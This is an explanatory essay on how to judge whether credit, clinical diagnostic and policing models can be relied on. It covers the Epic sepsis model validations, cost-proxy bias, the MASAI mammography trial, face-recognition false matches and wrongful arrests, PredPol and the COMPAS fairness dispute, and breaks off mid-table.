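For a few months Goldman Sachs gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let it use their record of buying Apple devices. It stopped after concluding that these data didn't make its decisions more accurate. Other unconventional data have been more useful. In 2020 Tobias Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. Facts such as the customer's type of phone and email provider predicted default about as well as a credit bureau's score (an AUC of 0.70 against 0.68), and combining the two raised the AUC to 0.74.

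Some newer studies of people without credit histories have no data on whether they repay loans. The model in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), which uses East African data, predicts whether someone has a bank account. The paper acknowledges this and argues that having an account is a reasonable stand-in for whether a lender could assess the person. But a person can lack an account because the nearest branch is far away, so a lender would be unwise to refuse people based on such a model.

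Mario Sanz-Guerrero and Javier Arroyo trained a language model on what LendingClub's borrowers had written about their loans and found that adding its score to an ordinary model improved the predictions somewhat. This is a fairly safe use, because the lender can test the combined model against repayments, at least for borrowers it approved.

Asking a general-purpose language model to make the decision is riskier. In a study first released in 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and gave them to leading models. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias removed nearly all of the gap in approvals. This shows that the model can treat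 otherwise identical applicants alike, but it doesn't show that the model's recommendations predict default.

Language models are harder to test than ordinary credit models. LendingClub's old records have been public for years, so a language model may have seen them in training, and a good result on those loans might partly reflect memorization. Testing on new loans avoids this problem, but a lender that waits two years for repayments may find that the supplier has already replaced the version it tested.

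## When can a clinician rely on a diagnostic or risk model?

A lender eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, but hospital records are harder to interpret because they show which illnesses doctors noticed and how patients fared after treatment. A model can predict those records accurately and still mislead a doctor about what a patient needs.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics can save the patient, but sepsis is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that recalculates every inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

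External validation means testing a model on people and places that played no part in building it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this with 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and found an AUC of only 0.63. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. Their figures give this table:

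| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged had not received prompt antibiotics, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose care the model might have improved.

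In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also an input to the model, so a patient could get a high score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Such scores improve the AUC without giving clinicians any warning. Singh's team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects a stricter test as well as a new hospital.

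In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed. The last point is fair, since a hospital might well think 38 checks worthwhile to treat one case of sepsis sooner. The threshold argument is weaker, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have increased the share of sepsis cases the model missed, which was already 67%.

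The Epic sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. These are the hospitals that most need a warning system. Sepsis is probably harder to identify there because so many patients have abnormal test results for other reasons.

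In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression. Epic also responded to earlier criticisms of how it had built the model, and let each hospital adjust the new version to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same four systems. Because Epic changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from using boosted trees.

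The researchers then looked for the threshold at which the new model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each health system:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
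| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. A hospital can't learn the right threshold from someone else's validation study, however good the study is.

The last column matters because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model could flag about 42% of all cases there in advance.

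Most alerts were still false, and many of the true ones came long before the sepsis began. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The absence of an alert shouldn't reassure a doctor much either. At Michigan, 98% of patients without an alert did not develop sepsis, compared with about 96% of all patients in the test.

The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched models. But the study didn't measure whether the new version saved lives. A clinician has good reason to examine a patient when the new version raises an alert, but much less reason to start or withhold treatment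 because of its score. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Testing a model in a new hospital may not reveal that it was built to predict the wrong outcome, because the new hospital may record that same outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that a model predicted its target well but misjudged which patients were sickest.

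American health systems used this commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. It scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race as an input.

Outsiders can rarely audit commercial software in this much depth. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, the researchers had the scores, the information the software used, and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. They compared Black and white patients who had the same score. A score R treats the two groups alike as a prediction of some outcome Y if

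E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where E stands for the average. With medical cost as Y, this was nearly true. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. With the number of chronic illnesses as Y, it was false. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

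The software was built to predict the cost of care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, because Black patients received less of it. The more accurately a model predicts cost, the more closely it reproduces that difference. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, and the Society of Actuaries had judged this software and nine similar products by how well they predicted cost.

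To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not quite match this result, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the software had calculated its scores.

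In a more practical test, the researchers changed what the model predicted. They trained new models in the same way on the same kind of data, one to predict total cost and another to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up, and tested both on patients they had held back from training. In the highest-risk 3%, the share of Black patients was 14.1% with the cost model and 26.7% with the illness model. The illness model's group accounted for a smaller share of the hospital's costs (12.1%, against 16.5%), which is a drawback only if the programme's purpose is to find expensive patients.

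Doctors did not make up for the model's wrong target. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Some bias may remain even in a model that predicts only illness, since people who see doctors less often have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed.

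### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The cost model went wrong because some patients had received too little care, but good care can also distort the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home.

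One of the programs being tested produced simple rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors told the team that this was probably a true pattern in the data, as Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

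The model therefore estimated

P(death | asthma, intensive care)

when the doctor deciding whether to send someone home needed

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

In a hypothetical hospital, 5% of asthmatic patients die under intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home. The model gives an asthmatic patient a risk of 5%, which is correct as long as doctors ignore the prediction. If they follow it and send her home, her risk becomes 20%.

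Testing the model on new patients would not expose the mistake, because the predicted 5% will match the records at any hospital that gives asthmatic patients intensive care. To find it, somebody has to know how the patients were treated or observe what happens when doctors act on the score.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. They could have corrected the network's handling of asthma too, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive care, for instance, and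 the network might then recommend sending them home.

That worry was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients, asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive treatment.

### When people consult a language model

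A model can also give good answers in a laboratory and be of little help to the people who consult it. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes how Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this with nearly 1,300 people, using scenarios that doctors had written about ten medical conditions. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model or whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine.

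The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports these results:

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 95% | Just over 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | About 44% |

People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, so the language models appear to have made people slightly worse at identifying it. The models didn't help people choose the right action either.

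Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. People gave the models incomplete information, partly because they didn't know which details mattered. Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had started suddenly, and was correctly told to seek help at once. The other called it a terrible headache, and was told that it might be a migraine and that she should rest in a dark room. Even when a model's answer included the right condition, some participants ignored it.

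The 95% measures how well the models did with a complete description, which real patients rarely supply. The people in the study were not ill themselves, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. Higher scores on medical exams would not be evidence of this, because exam questions already contain the relevant facts. A doctor who types a case summary into a language model can also leave out relevant facts, although she is more likely to know which ones to include.

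### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for relying on medical AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

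Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support had a 44% lower reading workload and found 29% more cancers. False positives did not increase, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, since some small tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore made their main outcome interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening or within two years. Many of these are tumours that the screening missed.

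Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results:

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom the screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, but allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore narrowly met its standard, but it didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, despite headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

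The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

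Adding the interval cancers gives a total of about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the other group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women in one group simply had more cancer, so most of the difference must be tumours that would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early will help some of these women, but others will be treated unnecessarily. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Showing that AI support saves lives would require longer follow-up.

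The trial supplied evidence that no test on stored mammograms could have. Such a test compares a program's answers with known diagnoses, so if the program spots a tumour that nobody ever found, its answer is marked wrong. The test also leaves out how radiologists respond to the program's marks, which they might ignore or trust too much. The trial's results include the effects of those responses.

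Random assignment matters because women whose scans are read with AI might otherwise differ from the rest. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* cites data from routine screening in which AI-assisted reading found 17.6% more cancers without recalling more women. That agrees with the Swedish result, but on its own it would not rule out other differences between the women or their radiologists.

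Radiologists in a similar screening programme therefore have good reason to let this software decide which mammograms need a second reader. The trial does not support letting the software clear mammograms by itself, because a radiologist looked at every one. The trial also does not show that different software would do as well.

### Other trials in practice

Few AI tools have evidence of this quality. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviewed 21 studies, of which 18 used existing records and only one was a randomised trial. None of the 21 measured whether patients ended up healthier.

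Randomised trials outside radiology have had mixed results. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes one where AI read heart tracings for signs of a weak heart. Doctors who got its results newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care. In another trial, a program searched health records for signs of dementia. The program alone did not increase diagnoses (10.3% of patients, against 12.4% under usual care), but the rate was 15.4% when clinics combined it with a questionnaire that patients filled in. The records alone may not have contained enough information, or doctors may have been readier to act when patients reported problems themselves.

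The same review includes an Australian study of a program that detects glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The program caught 65% of cases among the 277 people with usable photographs, but the clinics couldn't get a usable photograph for a substantial share of the participants. To estimate how many of her patients' cases the program would catch, a doctor has to count the failed photographs as well.

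Some British trials measure what happens to patients after the scan. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to AI or routine handling of chest X-rays, to test whether putting suspicious scans first leads to earlier diagnosis of lung cancer. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence in fracture detection* describes another, in which hospitals switch a fracture-detection program on and off in alternate months. The trial's main outcome is how many patients are sent to a fracture clinic unnecessarily, have to return to hospital or have other avoidable appointments.

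## When can police rely on a face match or a risk score?

Police use software to identify suspects from pictures, spot wanted people in crowds, and estimate where crime will happen or who will reoffend. Police records are a poor check on the software's accuracy because a mistaken match or forecast can lead to an arrest that looks like a success.

### How a face search works

A face recognition program contains a neural network that turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers. In training, the network learned to give similar lists to photographs of the same person, so the program can measure how alike two faces are by comparing their lists.

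A passport gate compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in her passport. A police search compares a picture of an unknown person with every photograph in a database and ranks the photographs by similarity. It can return the top few, or only those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Without a threshold, the search always returns somebody, even if the culprit isn't in the database.

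The size of the database matters a great deal. Let f be the chance that photographs of two strangers exceed the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photographs of strangers is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the false match rate, f, is one in a million. A passport gate would then accept one impostor in a million. A search of 180,000 photographs for someone who isn't among them would return at least one stranger 16% of the time. A search of 19 million, roughly the number in Britain's Police National Database, would return 19 strangers on average. Police can raise the threshold to avoid this, but the search then misses more of the people who are in the database.

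The American standards institute NIST regularly tests commercial face recognition programs, and the best make very few mistakes with good photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) says that a program from NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that in the August 2025 edition, ROC's program failed to put the right person first in just under 0.001% of searches of 1.6 million faces. NIST gives these rates as proportions, so the true figure may be 0.1% (a proportion of 0.001). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in most categories of the latest edition, but its announcement gave no error rates.

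NIST warned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that the low error rates it reported came from "mostly excellent" mugshots, taken with an attendant present. That year William Crumpler, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that one leading program's miss rate rose from 0.1% with mugshots to 9.3% with pictures of people who weren't posing. Programs have improved since then, but a still from a shop's ceiling camera doesn't resemble a mugshot. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) point out in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that test results carry over only to similar cases.

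### A test of Britain's national search

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the program they use, which the company Cognitec makes. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. With no threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were:

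| Threshold | Returned a stranger, if the person was not in the database | Found the person, if in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Police can't expect results this good. Most of the volunteers' photographs were clear, and the national database is about 100 times larger. If false matches increase with database size as in the formula above, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%.

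The rate of false matches also varied widely by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the search returned a stranger for 0.04% of pictures of white people, 4.0% of pictures of Asian people and 5.5% of pictures of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the exact figure for them is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

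These mistakes happen when the person in the picture isn't in the database, and they harm a stranger who looks like her and is usually from the same group. The laboratory calculated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. Black women make up about 1% of arrests in its figures, but they would be 9% of the strangers at the top of the list.

When police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition technology was biased, they raised the threshold for a match, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

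The drop in matches doesn't show that the higher threshold was worse. With good photographs, the software finds 92% of the people it should even at a threshold of 0.90. Most of the lost matches were therefore probably either to the wrong people or to real suspects in poor photographs. The chiefs could have found out which by following up a sample.

The Home Office says that trained staff check every result and that police always look for other evidence before acting. It has also bought a replacement program, which can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The tested version was old, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions are much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The data protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem (ICO's *Statement on the National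 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. Early in 2026, the press reported that police had held Alvi Choudhury, of Southampton, for ten hours after face recognition linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes.

### Arrests that rested on a match

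American police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people because of false face matches, according to the June 2026 Common Dreams article *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The true number is probably higher, because defendants don't always learn that police used a face search.

Robert Williams's case was the first to become widely known. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The shop's camera filmed him in poor light, with a cap shading his face. The following year the state police searched a database of about 49 million photographs for a face like the one in the video, and an old driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth in the results. The report they sent to Detroit stated in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

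A detective put Williams's licence photograph in a line-up with five others. He showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and the detective got a warrant.

In January 2020 police handcuffed Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the picture of the thief, he held it next to his face so that they could see it was someone else. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. At about the time of the theft, Williams had posted a video from his car on his way home from work, but nobody had asked where he was. Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024 (Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*). The city also agreed to stop making arrests based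 only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up.

A line-up adds little evidence to a face match, as the ACLU of Minnesota explains. A face search selects people who look like the culprit, so an innocent man it picks will probably resemble the culprit more than the other people in the line-up do. The witness then chooses him for the same reason the software did. A line-up is more informative when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his appearance, because an innocent suspect would then resemble the culprit only by coincidence.

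Police also skipped simple checks in other investigations. The accounts of Robert Dillon, Alain Vizcay Osorio and Angela Lipps below come from their lawsuits, as reported in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

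| Person arrested | Evidence | What police could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | Match and photo line-up | Whether the culprit had Oliver's tattoos |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Match and photo line-up | Whether the culprit was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Match and photo line-up | The culprit's food order and payment records; Dillon's phone location |
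| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Match | Whether he was at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Match | Whether she had ever been to North Dakota, where the thefts took place |

Lipps spent six months in jail. Christopher Gatlin, whom software reportedly misidentified in Missouri, spent more than 16 months in jail, according to the AI Incident Database.

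In Dillon's case, police ran the face search on phone photographs that an officer had taken of a screen showing the security video. According to the police report, the software was 93% confident. But a face search measures similarity, and the database held tens of millions of photographs. If ten people in it looked that similar to the man in the video, at most one could be the culprit, so the chance that it was Dillon would be about 10% at best. If the culprit wasn't in the database, the chance was zero. A search of number-plate cameras had also found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the town.

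Most of the known victims of such arrests are Black, though Dillon is white. Nobody knows the error rate across all searches, but Detroit's figures give some idea of it. Police there made 100 face searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and one led to Woodruff's arrest.

Police can reasonably rely on a match to decide whose whereabouts to check. In each of these cases, such a check might well have cleared the suspect before his arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI match.

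### Five wanted people in a crowd of 50,000

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. Almost everyone who walks past is not on the list, and this makes even a very low false positive rate a problem. Suppose 50,000 people pass, five of whom are on the watchlist. The system has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000:

true alerts = 0.80 × 5 = 4

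false alerts = 49,995 × 1/10,000 ≈ 5

Only four of the nine alerts (44%) are correct. An officer who knows only that the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 might think an alert is almost certainly correct.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) supplies real error rates for one program, from video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London. The program recognised 89% of the people it should have. The false positive rate was 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, and about a tenth of that with a watchlist of 1,800. The Metropolitan Police in London use a different program, and Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports only 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about 1 in 250,000. In a crowd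 of 50,000 with five wanted people, these rates would give:

| System | False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight, watchlist of 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 34% |
| Example above | 1 in 10,000 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 44% |
| Corsight, watchlist of 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 84% |
| Metropolitan Police, assuming 80% sensitivity | 1 in 250,000 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 95% |

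The shorter watchlist helps only if the five wanted people are still on it.

The Metropolitan Police ran a real deployment of this size at Oxford Circus on 23 July 2026. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records about 50,465 faces and 12 alerts. The force counted 11 alerts as confirmed true, one as true but unconfirmed and none as false, and it made four arrests. The system's false positive rate is therefore probably much lower than 1 in 10,000, although the force itself decides which alerts count as true. The record also can't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

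A false alert can do harm even without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved he wasn't the man on the watchlist. In the Met's last annual report, eight of ten false alerts involved Black people, but the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant (BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). That claim is hard to accept, because even if 30% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, and the alerts were independent, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people by chance less than once in 500 times.

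A system can also correctly recognise people from some groups more often than others. Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's live facial recognition system with nearly 200 volunteers. It found about half of those on the watchlist, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, and Computer Weekly reports that it recognised Black volunteers significantly more often than others. A Black offender was therefore more likely to be caught than a white one, even though false alerts were extremely rare. Essex Police paused its use of the system and believes a software update has since fixed the problem.

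The Met has good evidence that its cameras find wanted people. It credits them with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and police have charged or cautioned more than 1,400 of those arrested. Whether the cameras reduce crime is less clear. The force says crime fell by 10.5% from the previous year during a six-month trial in Croydon (UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*), but that comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from a general fall in crime. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex.

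### Forecasts that learn from police records

Some American police forces have used software that forecasts where crime will happen. One of the best-known programs, PredPol (later Geolitica), used past crime reports to mark small squares on a map for officers to patrol.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published method on drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded most drug crime in a few largely Black, poor neighbourhoods, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that people used drugs all over the city. The method would have sent officers back to the neighbourhoods that already had the most arrests. Black residents would have faced this extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

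Such forecasts can also reinforce themselves. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and police detect 20 in the district they patrol more heavily and 10 in the other. If they respond by moving patrols to the first district, they might detect 30 there and 5 in the other the next month. Police would then have recorded six times as many offences in the first district, even though both had the same amount of crime. When Lum and Isaac simulated extra detections wherever the program sent police, its forecasts for those places rose further.

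PredPol's makers said they did not use it to forecast drug crime, for this sort of reason. The problem is probably smaller for burglary, which victims usually report themselves. But a program may still forecast reported crimes poorly. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation, checked 23,631 of PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against later crime reports. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The journalists used only forecasts for places that police had not patrolled, so patrols couldn't have prevented the predicted crimes.

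Crime is rare in any one small area on any one day, so forecasts that are right once in 250 times could still be several times better than picking squares at random. In a 2015 study of trials in Los Angeles and Kent, George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, found that the method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. They also estimated that Los Angeles patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by 7.4%. A force with results like these might reasonably use the forecasts to plan patrols. But an officer shouldn't treat the people she meets in a marked square as suspects, since more than 99% of Plainfield's forecasts didn't match a reported crime.

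### The dispute over COMPAS

Risk scores for individual defendants raise a further question, about what it means for errors to be fair. COMPAS, the commercial score that a formula with two facts can match for accuracy, became the main example in 2016. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. They counted scores of five or more out of ten as high:

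| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with low scores | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and the tool's developer, Northpointe, disagreed about whether it was biased, though both were right about the figures. ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. Northpointe replied that the scores were about equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same risk for both groups. Among defendants with high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

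Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the figures come out this way. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV the positive predictive value. Among n people, the system correctly flags n × p × sensitivity. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and n × (1 − p) people do not reoffend. So

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If PPV and sensitivity are the same for two groups, the group with the higher p must have the higher false positive rate.

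Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A program gives everyone either a high score, which means a 60% risk, or a low score, which means a 20% risk. Both scores are perfectly calibrated in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low score, reoffend | 50 | 150 |
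| Low score, do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score as a similar person in group B. Now suppose another program has the same error rates in both groups, with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%:

| | Group A | Group B |
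|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| Low score, reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 350 | 490 |
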